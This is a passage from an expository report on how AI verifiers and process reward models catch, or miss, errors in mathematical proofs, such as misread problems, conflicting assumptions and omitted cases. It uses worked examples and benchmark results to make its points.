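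Before the experts saw the solutions, Gemini 3 Deep Think had reviewed each one under a fixed prompt. Its instructions were to analyse the problem independently first, then verify the solution line by line and search for unstated assumptions. It could mark each solution correct, wrong or fixable. It marked the solution based on a misinterpretation of the problem as correct, a verdict the prompt reserved for flawless work. It marked the other version's solution to Problem 5, which the experts accepted, as fixable and revised it.

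This is a single case, but its likely cause is general. A judge compares the solution with the problem as the judge understands it. If the judge shares the solver's misunderstanding, the solution will seem to match the problem, and reading more of it will only reinforce that impression. The "independent" analysis in the FirstProof check was also less independent than it sounds, since the judge was a closely related model and its prompt contained the solution as well as the problem. In the companion report, Feng and colleagues found that separating verification from the solver's chain of thought helped the model recognise flaws it had overlooked. That should help when a long train of thought has led the model into an error, but much less when the solver and the verifier have learned the same outdated definition.

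It should help to have someone who has not seen the solution read the problem. For the rectangle, that reader would list four requirements (integer sides, perimeter 20, unequal sides, largest area), and a judge could then check the solution against them. This is an inference from how the failures arose, not a measured result. Formal statements written in advance help in a similar way. For instance, OpenAI's formal proof concerning the Navier–Stokes equations used a statement that was already in the *Formal Conjectures* collection, with only technical adaptations. The people who wrote that statement did not need it to be provable, so a solver's misreading could not have shaped it.

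An independent reader still has only the written problem statement, and for Erdős-75 that statement was wrong. Catching the error took people who knew the purpose of the question. A judge without that knowledge can use difficulty as a rough substitute and be suspicious when a few lines solve a problem that has been open for decades. This check would have flagged many of the 50 misdirected solutions in the Erdős study, but it would have missed Erdős-75, where the misstated problem was not trivial. It would also have cast doubt on good solutions, so surprising ease is a good reason to reread the problem but a poor reason to reject the solution. The researchers put some of the four results they considered new at the level of student exercises, and another of the 13 followed from a passing remark in a 1981 paper.

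A judge that doesn't know a convention can also be too strict. Sun's system failed to verify a valid proof because the model did not assume that a group was linear. Before testing the system on a flawed proof from FirstProof, Sun added that condition to the text so that its absence would not be a distraction. Aletheia's prompts could have stated Bloom's conventions in the same way. This would have taken little effort and probably prevented some of the 50 misdirected solutions, though nobody knows how many.

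### Choosing a reading of an ambiguous problem

Some problems have no single correct reading, and a solver who picks one has not necessarily made a mistake. Erdős-728 concerns whole numbers a, b and n for which

a!·b! divides n!·(a + b − n)!

and asks how large the gap a + b − n can be. Taken literally, the question has a worthless answer. Set b = n. The gap is then a, and both products equal a!·n!, so the divisibility holds for every a and the gap can be as large as anyone likes.

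GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle, a system that writes Lean proofs, produced a proof of a more interesting statement. Sothanaphan (2026), in *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728*, translated it into ordinary mathematics. He points out that the unrestricted question has easy families of solutions, and says that one way to exclude them is to require a and b to be at most (1 − ε)n for some ε > 0. The theorem then states that for any constants 0 < C₁ < C₂ and 0 < ε < 1/2 there are infinitely many triples (a, b, n), with a and b both between εn and (1 − ε)n, that satisfy the divisibility and

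C₁ log n < a + b − n < C₂ log n.

This solves a different problem from the one set, but it would be unfair to call it a misreading. The write-up states the restriction and gives a reason for it, and the restriction makes the task harder. The solution to the rectangle problem changed an unambiguous problem into an easier one without saying so or giving a reason.

*Formal Conjectures* repaired the same problem differently, by requiring ε to be small and capping the gap at a constant multiple of log n. For large n, this also excludes the family with b = n. The theorem meets both sets of restrictions, so preferring the other repair is no reason to reject it. When a solver can't tell which reading the author meant, the safest course is to prove a result that covers all the plausible ones.

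The slice filtration problem in FirstProof is harder to classify. The experts agreed that the wording of Problem 5 was ambiguous, and the older sense of the term had once been legitimate. They still treated the solution as a misinterpretation, because a mathematician today would not read the term that way. A different panel might have graded the proof by the older definition and added a note about the difference.

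Even for Erdős-728, how much the theorem settles depends on how the problem is read. It answers whether the gap can exceed every fixed multiple of log n, but gives only a lower bound on the largest possible gap. According to Sothanaphan, Terence Tao observed that the same argument works for much larger gaps, up to exp(c√(log n)) for some small constant c.

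## Assumptions that conflict between distant steps

A solution can answer the right question and still fail because two of its steps rely on assumptions that cannot both be true. Each step is acceptable on its own, and every step between them may be correct, so a reader can find the error only by comparing the two steps.

A correct proof can contain contradictory statements. A proof by cases can assume that n is even and later that n is odd, and the usual proof that √2 is irrational is meant to reach a contradiction. A judge that searched only for contradictory statements, without tracking which assumptions apply at each step, would reject both proofs.

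### How the conflict arises

One way such conflicts arise is that a proof keeps using an assumption from one case after that case has ended. Suppose a proof about a nonzero number a first takes the case a > 0 and divides an inequality by a, then handles a < 0 separately. Ten steps later, in a part of the argument meant to cover both cases, it divides another inequality by a and keeps the direction of the inequality sign. That is valid only for positive a, but the step looks exactly like the earlier division, which was correct.

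A symbol can also change its meaning. Here is a false proof that the sum of two even numbers is always a multiple of 4. Since m is even, m = 2k for some integer k. Since n is even, n = 2k for some integer k. So m + n = 4k. The conclusion fails for m = 2 and n = 4, whose sum is 6. Each of the first two statements is a normal way to describe an even number, but the second reuses k, which the first has already fixed. This mistake is much harder to see when the two definitions are pages apart.

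A proof can use "without loss of generality" to treat only one of several interchangeable cases, but an earlier assumption may mean the cases are no longer interchangeable. Suppose a problem concerns two whole numbers with an odd sum, so that one is even and the other odd. A solution calls the even one a and later assumes, without loss of generality, that a is the larger. Either assumption would be valid on its own, but once a is the even number, the labels can't be swapped. The rest of the argument therefore covers 4 and 3 but not 2 and 3.

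In a circular argument, a claim supports its own premise. For example, a solution might study the sequence that starts at 1 and follows the rule xₙ₊₁ = √(2 + xₙ), which gives 1, 1.73, 1.93 and so on. The solution shows that the sequence increases, then argues that the terms stay below 2 because the limit is 2 and an increasing sequence can't pass its limit. It finds the limit L by solving L = √(2 + L), which is legitimate if a limit exists. To show that one exists, it cites the theorem that an increasing sequence with an upper bound converges, and gives 2 as the bound. Every claim here is true, and the only conflict is in the order of proof, because the solution uses the limit to prove the bound and the bound to prove that the limit exists.

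A circular solution must at some point use a claim before proving it. A strict stepwise judge rejects that step because nothing earlier supports it. A judge that accepts "as we show below" has to keep track of the unproved claim and check that the later proof doesn't depend on it.

### A square root and a forgotten condition

Besides using an assumption that no longer applies, a solver can forget one that still does. Here is a six-step solution to the equation √(x + 6) = x.

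1. We want every real number x with √(x + 6) = x.
2. A square root is never negative, so x cannot be negative.
3. Squaring both sides gives x + 6 = x².
4. Rearranging gives x² − x − 6 = 0.
5. This factors as (x − 3)(x + 2) = 0, so x = 3 or x = −2.
6. The solutions are x = 3 and x = −2.

Steps 2 and 6 conflict. Step 5 is correct, since it is only the claim that any solution must be one of two numbers. Step 6 is the stronger claim that both numbers are solutions, which contradicts step 2 for −2.

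A judge that compares step 6 with step 5 finds the same two numbers in both. To catch the error, it must apply the condition x ≥ 0 from step 2, which steps 3 to 5 never mention. A judge with the prefix view can see step 2 but may not check it, and a judge that sees only the last step or two cannot check it.

A reader can't detect the error from the wording of step 6 either. For the equation √(5x − 6) = x, the same method leads to x² − 5x + 6 = 0, whose roots are 2 and 3. Both are positive and solve the original equation, so a last step that listed both would be correct.

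A careful judge could reject step 6 without using step 2. Squaring an equation can introduce false roots, and here −2 satisfies x + 6 = x² but not the original equation, so listing every root as a solution is unjustified. The judge would still have to compare step 6 with the squaring in step 3. Someone could also find the error by substituting −2 into the original equation, without reading the steps.

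### Judges' scores on planted contradictions

In *PRMBENCH*, Song, Su and colleagues (2025) tested 25 models on errors sorted by type. Their benchmark has 6,216 examples and 83,456 step labels in nine categories. For eight categories, they had GPT-4o rewrite fully correct solutions from Lightman and colleagues' collection to contain a particular kind of error. The ninth contains only correct solutions. Five volunteers inspected a tenth of the examples and judged more than 92% of the changes correct, so a few percent of the labels may be wrong.

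*Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (Pisano and Navigli, 2026) describes the benchmark's score as the average of two standard F1 scores, based on precision and recall, one for wrong steps and one for sound steps. A judge that passed every step would still get about 46, and random guessing gets 50.

The table gives average scores in the four relevant categories for 14 open process reward models, seven open language models prompted as critics, and four proprietary models prompted the same way.

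| Category | Planted error | Process reward models | Open critics | Proprietary critics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical soundness | a step contradicts established fact | 61.5 | 56.4 | 72.4 |
| Step consistency | a step contradicts another step | 58.1 | 61.2 | 68.6 |
| Non-circular logic | the reasoning loops back to an earlier step | 52.9 | 50.1 | 62.0 |
| Prerequisite sensitivity | a necessary premise or condition is missing | 54.4 | 51.2 | 61.6 |

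Of these, only step consistency directly tests for conflict between steps, and empirical soundness is the closest to a local error. Circular logic and prerequisite sensitivity are less closely related to such conflicts. Song and colleagues treat circular logic as a form of redundancy, in which the solution returns to a point it has already reached, but such a solution need not use a claim to prove its own premise. Prerequisite sensitivity concerns a missing assumption rather than two that conflict.

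If stepwise judges were especially weak on distant conflicts, they should score much lower on step consistency than on empirical soundness. Process reward models score 3.4 points lower on step consistency and proprietary critics 3.8 points lower, but open critics score 4.8 points higher. Human testers did about equally well on both, at 85.0 and 84.8.

Even the 3.4-point difference may be due more to the scoring than to the judges. Step-consistency examples average 1.6 wrong steps out of 14.2, compared with 2.8 out of 13.8 for empirical soundness. When wrong steps are rarer, the same rate of false alarms lowers the F1 for wrong steps more. Suppose a judge is equally good at both categories, catching half the wrong steps and wrongly flagging a tenth of the sound ones. If the score pools all steps in a category, this judge gets about 71 on empirical soundness and 68 on step consistency.

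That calculation doesn't explain the low scores for non-circular logic and prerequisite sensitivity, where the same judge would also get about 71. These errors do seem harder for the models to detect. But a redundant loop may contain only true and well-supported statements, so a judge trained to look for false steps would pass it. The low score for non-circular logic is therefore weak evidence of whether the judge can remember an assumption.

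Much of the weakness is general. Across the benchmark, the process reward model ReasonEval-7B passed 95.5% of sound steps but caught only 21.2% of wrong ones. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, one of the two models with the highest overall score, passed 89.0% and caught 49.8%. Long prefixes don't seem to be the main obstacle, since process reward models did better on wrong steps that came later in a solution. But Song and colleagues did not break that result down by category, so performance on contradictions could still decline in later steps.

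### Newer models and planning data

Pisano and Navigli tried to improve process reward models with examples from planning puzzles, such as rearranging stacked blocks with a robot arm. A computer program can label these examples exactly. An action scores zero if its preconditions don't hold in the current state, as when an arm already holding a block tries to pick up another. Judging an action therefore requires knowing what earlier actions changed, which is similar to knowing which assumptions are still in effect in an argument.

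The full dataset covers about a million actions in 11 kinds of puzzle, one of which the researchers used only for testing. The table shows the effect on two process reward models with about 7 billion parameters each. One was the strongest public model of its size, and the other was trained on Math-Shepherd, a collection of automatically estimated step labels.

| Model | Empirical soundness | Step consistency | Non-circular logic | Prerequisite sensitivity |
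|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 71.8 | 67.3 | 55.1 | 57.6 |
| The same, with planning data | 73.7 | 69.1 | 60.1 | 60.2 |
| Model trained on Math-Shepherd | 57.5 | 52.6 | 50.2 | 51.7 |
| The same, with planning data | 66.7 | 60.7 | 55.7 | 56.8 |

Planning data raised every score in the table but didn't narrow the gap between step consistency and empirical soundness, which went from 4.5 to 4.6 points for the first model and from 4.9 to 6.0 for the second. If the puzzles had specifically taught the models to track assumptions, step consistency should have gained more, so the models seem to have become better judges in general.

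Pisano and Navigli also read 100 examples and report, without giving counts, that the models trained on puzzles were better at flagging steps that introduced an invalid assumption or an unjustified constraint. Neither paper tests anything close to the strongest judges of 2026, so the scores are better evidence about small process reward models than about those judges.

### Planted and natural conflicts

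The benchmark's contradictions may be easier to find than those solvers produce. When GPT-4o alters a step in a correct solution, most of the surrounding text still fits the original version, so the altered step may clash with several others at once. A solver that makes the same mistake will usually build on it, so its later steps will agree with the mistake. The benchmark's errors are all planted, so its scores can't measure the size of this difference.

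The definition of step consistency also doesn't specify how far apart the conflicting steps must be. A contradiction between neighbouring steps counts as much as one between steps 2 and 12, so a judge could do well on the category by catching only the nearby ones. Some contradictory steps can be rejected without comparing them to others. Song and colleagues illustrate their benchmark with a solution by OpenAI's o1 in which step 5 is inconsistent with step 3, but step 5 also relies on an incorrect theory, so an expert could have rejected it without reading step 3. One process reward model accepted step 5 anyway, and another correctly rejected it but also rejected step 4, which was sound.

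The scores give only weak evidence that stepwise judges are unusually poor at finding conflicts between steps. The judges could still be much worse at finding distant conflicts that arise naturally, because the benchmark doesn't isolate those. A better test would use conflicts from real solutions and report detection rates by the number of steps between the conflicting steps.

### Coherent failure in long procedures

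Evidence about natural errors comes from tasks that require following a long manual. In *Tasks over Application Manuals*, Soni, Murtaza and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 assign diagnosis codes to hospital discharge summaries, under rules spread over more than 3,000 pages, and calculate offence levels under the US federal sentencing guidelines. The best of four set-ups produced exactly the right set of codes in 1% of cases, and the best set-up for sentencing got the offence level right in 15.5%.

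The researchers then examined 50 failed runs, 25 from each task, in which the model alternated between reasoning and looking up passages. They labelled each run by where it first visibly went wrong.

| Failure | Medical coding | Sentencing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global inconsistency | 22 | 16 | 38 |
| Stopped before finishing | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Missed a required element | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The label "global inconsistency" usually covers errors other than open conflict between two steps. In medical coding, the model typically chose the wrong term or family of codes early and then worked consistently within it, so its steps fit together but didn't match the patient's record. Some of the sentencing failures are closer to a true conflict, because the model combined results from different parts of the calculation without checking the overall state.

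Soni and colleagues present the labels as a description of recurring patterns, so 76% is not an estimate of how often long procedures fail this way. The figure counts errors a model produced and doesn't measure whether a judge would have detected them. It does support the worry about planted errors. A wrong choice that the model follows faithfully leaves few contradictions for a judge to find, and those may only show up when a step is compared with the original case, many steps back.

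### Where an error begins and where it shows

A label based on the first visible fault can also mark the wrong step. In *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) distinguish the step that introduces an error from the step where a checker can first see it. One of their examples asks what damaged the insulin-producing cells of a ten-year-old boy with diabetes. Step 2 of the answer makes an unsupported causal claim. Steps 3 and 4 give plausible facts about genes and the immune system. The first obvious mistake is in step 5, which refers to beta cells that produce furosemide, a diuretic drug. A checker that worked forwards identified step 5 as the error, but the annotated error is at step 2.

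When two steps conflict, the conflict becomes visible only at the later step, but the error may be in either one. In the square-root solution, step 2 is right and step 6 is wrong. If step 2 had instead wrongly said that x cannot be positive, and the solution had still ended with the correct answer, x = 3, the conflict would again appear at step 6. A judge that assumed the earlier steps were correct would then reject step 6, even though it was correct.

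Wang and colleagues define two checks on each step i of a solution.

- The incoming check, Iᵢ, is 1 if the problem and the earlier steps support step i, and 0 otherwise.
- The outgoing check, Oᵢ, is 1 if step i is a valid basis for step i + 1, and 0 otherwise.

An ordinary forward checker stops at the first step with Iᵢ = 0. Their system, PRO, also stops at a step with Iᵢ = 1 and Oᵢ = 0, which appears to follow from earlier steps but doesn't properly support later ones. They prove that this combined rule never stops later than the forward checker and sometimes stops earlier. They also prove that no rule using only the incoming checks can always find the same stopping point, because two solutions can have identical incoming results and different outgoing ones. Both results follow quite directly from the definitions. They concern where a problem becomes detectable, and a failed outgoing check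 doesn't establish which step is wrong.

PRO therefore re-examines a suspicious pair of steps in smaller pieces and, if the problem persists, lists up to five possible origins from the whole solution. It rewrites each candidate and tests whether the repair makes the reasoning consistent, then ranks the candidates.

The researchers tested PRO on 450 medical solutions, half of them with a planted error. Using Llama 3.3 70B, a forward checker found the exact first error in 12.4% of the flawed solutions and PRO in 27.1%, while the two passed similar shares of the sound solutions. Using Qwen2.5 32B, the forward checker found the first error in 27.6% of the flawed solutions and PRO in 40.0%, but PRO passed only 71.1% of the sound solutions, compared with 81.8% for the forward checker.

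When Llama read each whole solution once, it found the first error in only 11.6% of the flawed medical solutions. DeepSeek-V3.2, reading the same way, found it in 44.9%, slightly more than PRO's 42.2%, but accepted only a third of the sound solutions, compared with about half for PRO.

In an arithmetic task whose depth the researchers could vary, the forward checker slightly outscored PRO at the smallest size, 99.4% to 98.4%. At the largest size, PRO led 56.5% to 46.6%. This fits the idea that errors show up further from their origin as reasoning gets longer. But PRO also does more work on each suspicious solution, which could explain some of its lead.

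The outgoing check alone doesn't explain the improvement. On grade-school problems from *PROCESSBENCH*, the full system located 68.1% of first errors, while a version with none of the three additions located 56.3%. A version with the outgoing check and the closer examination but no final ranking located 44.9%. Detecting a problem between two steps seems to help only if the system then finds its source.

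PRO can also miss the errors discussed here. Its outgoing check compares each step only with the next one, so it never compares steps 2 and 6 of the square-root solution. If the incoming check passes step 6, PRO reports no error and never reaches the stage that considers the whole solution.

### Reviewing a proof after its parts have passed

The long-proof system *Stellar Colosseum* addresses conflicts between distant steps by reviewing a proof twice, first in parts and then as a whole. It starts by outlining the proof, dividing it into sections and recording which earlier results each section may use. Separate model calls can then write independent sections in parallel. This saves time, but sections written separately may use a symbol differently or rely on incompatible versions of a condition.

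The recorded dependencies help prevent circular reasoning. A section may use only sections that are already complete, so no chain of permitted uses can lead back to its starting point. The argument can still be circular if a section relies on a result that the plan doesn't list, so the system's reviewers look for undeclared dependencies.

A local reviewer checks each finished section against its assigned task and the completed sections it depends on. If the section fails, the system rewrites only that section. Once every section has passed, the global reviewer reads the original problem and the assembled proof, with the local reviews as background. It looks for results used under the wrong assumptions, inconsistent notation, omitted cases, and a conclusion that doesn't match the problem. It also checks whether the finished proof treats a claim as unconditional when a local reviewer accepted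 it only conditionally.

For the global review, several model calls write independent reviews, which the system merges in stages. One review that identifies a specific fatal defect, such as a conflict between steps, is enough to reject the proof even if most reviews are favourable. This should help catch errors that most reviewers miss, but a mistaken objection can also get a proof rejected unless a later stage removes it. After a rejection, the system revises the affected sections or the outline, or returns to looking for a new strategy.

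The results don't show how much this second review adds. On 300 theorem-proving tasks from theoretical computer science, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 30.3% when asked directly and 54.0% within the system, according to an automated grader that had reference proofs. That gain combines the effects of the search for a strategy, the division into sections and both levels of review, and no comparison run removed only the global review.

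Another result gives indirect evidence of the reviewers' reliability. The researchers ran the system with two different models and used the internal verifier from one run to choose which proof to submit. This solved 64.7% of the tasks, compared with 55.0% for the better run alone, so the verifier's verdicts were informative about correctness. Choosing with eight separate critiques by the other model instead solved 71.0%. These figures don't measure how many of the flawed proofs contained a conflict between sections, or how many such conflicts the global review caught after the local reviews had missed them.

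## Cases left out without justification

A reader can find a conflict between two steps by comparing them. When a solution leaves out a case, the reader has nothing to compare and has to work out what should have been there.

### The logic of coverage

A proof by cases divides the possibilities into cases C₁ to Cₙ and shows that a claim Q holds in each. The conclusion that Q always holds needs n + 1 premises:

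C₁ ⇒ Q, C₂ ⇒ Q, …, Cₙ ⇒ Q, and (C₁ or C₂ or … or Cₙ).

Solutions often leave the last premise, the coverage claim, unwritten because it is obvious, as when the cases are even and odd integers. If the claim is false and unwritten, a stepwise judge can correctly approve every case and be left with only the conclusion to mark as wrong. One of the annotation rules described earlier puts the error there.

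Whether a set of cases is complete depends on the problem and on what the proof has already assumed. The cases n ≤ 3 and n ≥ 4 cover every integer but not every real number. A proof that has already assumed n is odd can consider only remainders 1 and 3 when dividing n by 4. So even when a solution says its cases cover every possibility, a judge may need the problem and some earlier steps to check this.

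Overlapping cases do no harm in a proof, since Q is just proved twice where they overlap, but they matter in counting. From 1 to 10 there are five even numbers and three multiples of 3, but only seven numbers of either kind, because 6 is both.

### Other omissions with the same structure

A solution that generalises from examples treats a few cases as if they were all the cases. *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) describes a collection of 5,062 model-written proofs that expert judges marked correct or incorrect. In one, Grok 3 Mini had to prove a geometrical claim about every acute-angled triangle. It considered the equilateral triangle, cited a calculation for one other triangle, attributed the numerical discrepancies to rounding, and concluded that the claim always holds. Checking individual triangles could have disproved the claim by turning up a counterexample,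 but could not have proved it, however many were checked.

A proof of an "if and only if" statement can omit one of its two directions. Suppose a problem asks whether a whole number above 3 is prime if and only if it is one more or one less than a multiple of 6. A solver might answer yes because all other whole numbers above 3 are divisible by 2 or 3. That is true, but it only proves that primes above 3 have this form. The converse is false, since 25 is one more than 24 but isn't prime.

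Boundary values are also easy to forget. To find the largest value of x³ − 3x for x between −2 and 3, a solver might set the derivative to zero, get x = −1 and x = 1, calculate the values 2 and −2, and answer 2. Those calculations are right, but the largest value on an interval can also occur at an endpoint, and at x = 3 the expression equals 18.

Some omissions are visible in a single step. A solver who divides x² = 3x by x gets x = 3 and loses the solution x = 0. Dividing by x requires x to be nonzero, so a judge can object to that step without looking for a missing case elsewhere.

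### A missing root and a missing remainder

Here is a four-step solution to the equation |x − 1| + |x + 2| = 5 for real x.

1. If x ≥ 1, neither x − 1 nor x + 2 is negative, so the equation becomes (x − 1) + (x + 2) = 5.
2. This simplifies to 2x + 1 = 5, so x = 2, which is at least 1 as required.
3. If −2 < x < 1, the equation becomes (1 − x) + (x + 2) = 5, or 3 = 5, which is impossible.
4. The only solution is x = 2.

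The solution omits the case x ≤ −2. In that case the equation becomes (1 − x) + (−x − 2) = 5, which gives x = −3, so the correct answer is −3 and 2.

Steps 1 to 3 are correct, and step 4 seems to summarize them accurately, since one case gave x = 2 and the other gave no solution. A judge who sees the whole argument still has to check whether the two ranges cover the whole number line. The expressions inside the bars change sign at −2 and 1, so there should be three ranges.

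The next problem asks for every prime p such that p² + 2 is also prime.

1. If p = 3, then p² + 2 = 11, which is prime.
2. If p leaves remainder 1 on division by 3, so does p², and p² + 2 is therefore a multiple of 3.
3. Since p² + 2 is greater than 3, it is not prime in that case.
4. The only such prime is p = 3.

The solution omits the primes that leave remainder 2 when divided by 3, such as 2, 5 and 11. Their squares also leave remainder 1, so p² + 2 is a multiple of 3 and not prime. The answer, p = 3, is correct, but the proof covers only about half of the primes.

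Leaving out a case changes the answer only if the case contains something that belongs in the answer, such as another root or a larger maximum. The range x ≤ −2 contains a root, so a comparison with an answer key would catch its omission. The primes with remainder 2 contribute nothing, so the complete proof ends with the same answer, and no test of the answer alone could show that they were left out.

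The first omission is harder to catch without a key. Substituting x = 2 into the equation confirms that 2 is a solution but not that it is the only one. A judge could notice that the left side is the sum of the distances from x to 1 and to −2, which doesn't change when x is reflected about −½, the midpoint of 1 and −2. The reflection of 2 is −3, so −3 must also be a solution.

### Correct answers to inequality problems

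The largest set of measurements on this kind of error comes from inequality problems. *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (Sheng, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) introduces IneqMath, a benchmark with 200 original test problems written by medallists of International Mathematical Olympiad standard. It also has 100 development problems and 1,252 training problems adapted from two textbooks.

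The problems come in two formats so that each one has an answer to check. In 104 of the test problems, the solver chooses the relation between two expressions, such as ≤ or ≥. In the other 96, the solver finds the best constant in an inequality. A simple example is finding the largest C such that a + b ≥ C√(ab) for all positive a and b.

Setting a = b = 1 in a + b ≥ C√(ab) gives 2 ≥ C, which proves that no constant above 2 works, but not that 2 works for every a and b. That requires a general argument, such as rearranging (√a − √b)² ≥ 0 into a + b ≥ 2√(ab). A solver who tries a few values and reports the smallest ratio (a + b)/√(ab) will often get the right constant without proving that it works in every case.

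Sheng and colleagues therefore use one model judge to check the final answer and four others to check the reasoning. A solution counts as correct overall only if it passes all five.

| Judge of reasoning | Fault it looks for | Agreement with human labels | Average share of solutions failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toy Case | a general conclusion based only on special values | 91% | 59.7% |
| Logical Gap | unsupported claims and skipped steps | 96% | 85.0% |
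| Numerical Approximation | improper use of rounded values | 96% | 26.9% |
| Numerical Computation | arithmetic mistakes | 71% | 6.8% |

The agreement figures come from 80 development examples, and the failure rates are averages over 24 models. The Toy Case judge is the most relevant to missing cases. The Logical Gap judge covers many other faults, such as claiming that "a numerical check confirms" a minimum without showing the check.

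On average, the models gave the right answer to 43.0% of the problems, but only 5.0% of their solutions passed all five judges. Grok 3 mini had the largest drop, from 71.5% to 6.0%. OpenAI's o3 had the best overall score, 21.0%, with 37.0% of its answers correct.

The judges' mistakes can explain only a little of this drop. If each of the four judges of reasoning wrongly failed 5% of sound solutions, independently of the others, together they would fail about 19%. That would reduce 43% to about 35%, not to 5%.

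The drop is not entirely due to missing cases either, since a solution also fails if it skips a calculation or rounds a value. However, based on the published rates for Grok 3 mini, at least 47.5% of its solutions, or 95 of 200, combined a right answer with a generalisation that the Toy Case judge considered unjustified. The model gave the right answer 71.5% of the time, but only 24.0% of its solutions passed that judge.

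These models date from 2024 and the first half of 2025, and the main comparison limited the reasoning models to 10,000 tokens of output. With a higher limit, o3's overall accuracy levelled off at around 31%, while o1's was 8.0% at every limit from 5,000 to 40,000. The rates are therefore a poor guide to newer models, but they show how often a correct answer can come with a flawed argument.

Human graders have found smaller drops in accuracy on other problems. Dekoninck and colleagues examined proofs for 112 problems from competitions that normally grade only the final answer. Requiring a valid proof as well as a right answer reduced Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy by 8% and o3's by almost 30%. Their graders forgave small omissions, which may explain part of the difference from IneqMath.

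### What the IneqMath judges read

Sheng and colleagues call their four judges of reasoning "step-wise", but each prompt includes the original problem and the complete solution. The Toy Case and Logical Gap judges return a single True or False for the solution and quote or summarise any faulty step. In this report's terms, they are whole-solution judges, each checking for one kind of fault.

The Toy Case judge needs the full view because it must flag a conclusion based on special values unless a rigorous or general argument later supports it. A judge with only the prefix view couldn't apply that exception when it reached the conclusion, because the supporting argument might come next. The prompt also permits uses of special values such as exploring a problem, checking when two sides are equal, or showing that an inequality fails.

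Sheng and colleagues also tried a single general-purpose model that assessed the answer and all four kinds of fault at once. Its judgments matched the human labels poorly on the same 80 examples. They conclude that dividing the evaluation into narrower questions makes model judges more reliable. The comparison provides little evidence on whether judges should read one step at a time or a whole solution, because the specialised judges also read the whole solution.

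The agreement figures for the specialised judges are probably somewhat too high. The researchers tried eight models for the Toy Case and Logical Gap roles and chose one for each role partly by its score on these examples. Agreement in the Logical Gap role ranged from 64.6% for GPT-4o mini to 96.3% for o4-mini, the model they chose. With only 80 examples, some of o4-mini's lead could be due to luck.

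### Restricted cases that the judges accepted

Two of the mistakes that Sheng and colleagues publish involve missing cases, and in both the judge had the whole solution in front of it. The first problem asks for the largest C such that

(a² + 1)(b² + 1)(c² + 1) ≥ (ab + bc + ca − abc)² + C·abc

for all non-negative a, b and c. The solution sets a = b = c = t, which reduces the condition to C ≤ 6t² − 6t + 3/t + 1/t³ for every positive t. It uses calculus to find that the right side has a minimum of 4, at t = 1, and answers C = 4.

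That proves that C can't exceed 4, but not that 4 works when a, b and c differ. The Toy Case judge passed the solution for using a general calculus-based method. The calculus covered every value of t, but t described only the triples of equal numbers.

The second problem is to find the smallest C such that x(x − y)(z − x) ≤ C for all x, y and z between 0 and 1. The solution assumes "without loss of generality" that y = z = 1 and studies the remaining function of x. This assumption is unjustified because changing y or z changes the expression. The Logical Gap judge still passed the solution because the solution showed all the derivative steps and checked all the critical points.

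The solution's final inference is wrong even in the restricted case. It finds a minimum of −4/27 and a maximum of 0, but gives 4/27 as the answer instead of 0. By coincidence, 4/27 is correct, since the expression reaches that value at x = 2/3, y = 0 and z = 1. The judge missed both this ordinary non sequitur and the omitted cases, and a comparison with the answer key would also have missed them.

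The division of work between the judges may have contributed to the second mistake. The Logical Gap prompt forbids flagging special substitutions used to infer the direction of an inequality, because the Toy Case judge handles those. A substitution introduced by "without loss of generality" could count as either type of error, so both judges could fail to flag it. The researchers attribute the mistake to the judge checking the deductions within a case but overlooking whether the choice of case is valid.

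Solvers also use symmetry to justify considering only equal values. One IneqMath problem asks for the maximum of abc + bcd + cde + dea + eab for five positive numbers with a sum of 5. o4-mini claimed that symmetry forces the numbers to be equal at the maximum, and correctly answered 5. Symmetry doesn't guarantee this. If x and y are non-negative and x + y = 2, the largest value of x² + y² is 4, when one number is 2 and the other is 0, while equal numbers give only 2. Because o4-mini stated its reason, a judge can reject that sentence directly. The two solutions that the judges wrongly passed gave no reason to examine, either for the substitution a = b = c = t or for the words "without loss of generality".

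### The skipped number 19

A judge with the prefix view can sometimes find an omission by working out what the solution should have done next. *R-PRM* (She, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a process reward model, also called R-PRM, that writes an analysis of each step before judging it. The analysis covers the earlier steps, the purpose of the current step, the source of its data, its consistency and any calculation errors. The model then answers yes or no, and its score is the average probability of a yes over several analyses, ten by default.

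The task is to find the smallest two-digit prime that is not an emirp, where an emirp is defined as an integer that becomes a prime when its digits are reversed. The primes 11, 13 and 17 are emirps because their reversals, 11, 31 and 71, are prime. The answer is 19, because its reversal is 91 = 7 × 13.

The solution states in step 7 that 19 is prime but never reverses its digits. Step 8 then covers 23, correctly stating that 32 is not prime and concluding that 23 is not an emirp. Two other process reward models gave step 8 high scores.

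| Process reward model | Score for step 8 |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 0.99 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | 0.86 |
| R-PRM | 0.05 |

According to She and colleagues, R-PRM inferred that the solution had to check the primes in ascending order, went back to step 7, and tested 19. The excerpt they print from its analysis is less specific, criticizing the solution for settling on 23 without properly checking for smaller primes that are not emirps.

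Whether Step 8 is sound depends on how much it is taken to claim. Its statements about 23 and 32 are true, and they are enough to show that 23 is not an emirp. R-PRM's analysis treats the step as also claiming that 23 is the smallest such prime, which is false. A judge that checked only the reversal would have no reason to give the step a low score.

Because She and colleagues chose this example to show their system's strengths, it doesn't establish how often R-PRM finds missing cases. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which missed this omission, had a higher average F1 score on *PROCESSBENCH* as a whole (73.5) than R-PRM (70.4). R-PRM also passed fewer of the correct solutions to problems from OlympiadBench, a set of competition questions (67.8% compared with 85.5%).

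The example was also favourable to a judge with the prefix view, because the solution followed a well-known list in order and the next item was easy to predict. In most proofs by cases the order is arbitrary, so a case that seems to be missing may still appear later. A judge could list the cases it expects before reading, such as three ranges for the absolute-value equation or three remainders for the primes, and check the solution against that list at the end. This requires the judge to do part of the solver's work, and mistakes in the judge's list would make the check unreliable.

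The format of a judge's report can make omitted cases easier or harder to record. Dekoninck and colleagues had o4-mini list up to four possible issues in each proof for their human graders, with suggested categories that included "Overgeneralization" and "Missing Edge Cases". The model describes where each issue occurs but, unlike Huang and Yang's examiner, may leave the quotation blank if the issue spans more than a very small part of the proof. The graders reported that the lists helped them find errors faster and more accurately, but the researchers did not separately measure the effect on missing cases.

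### When an omission is harmless

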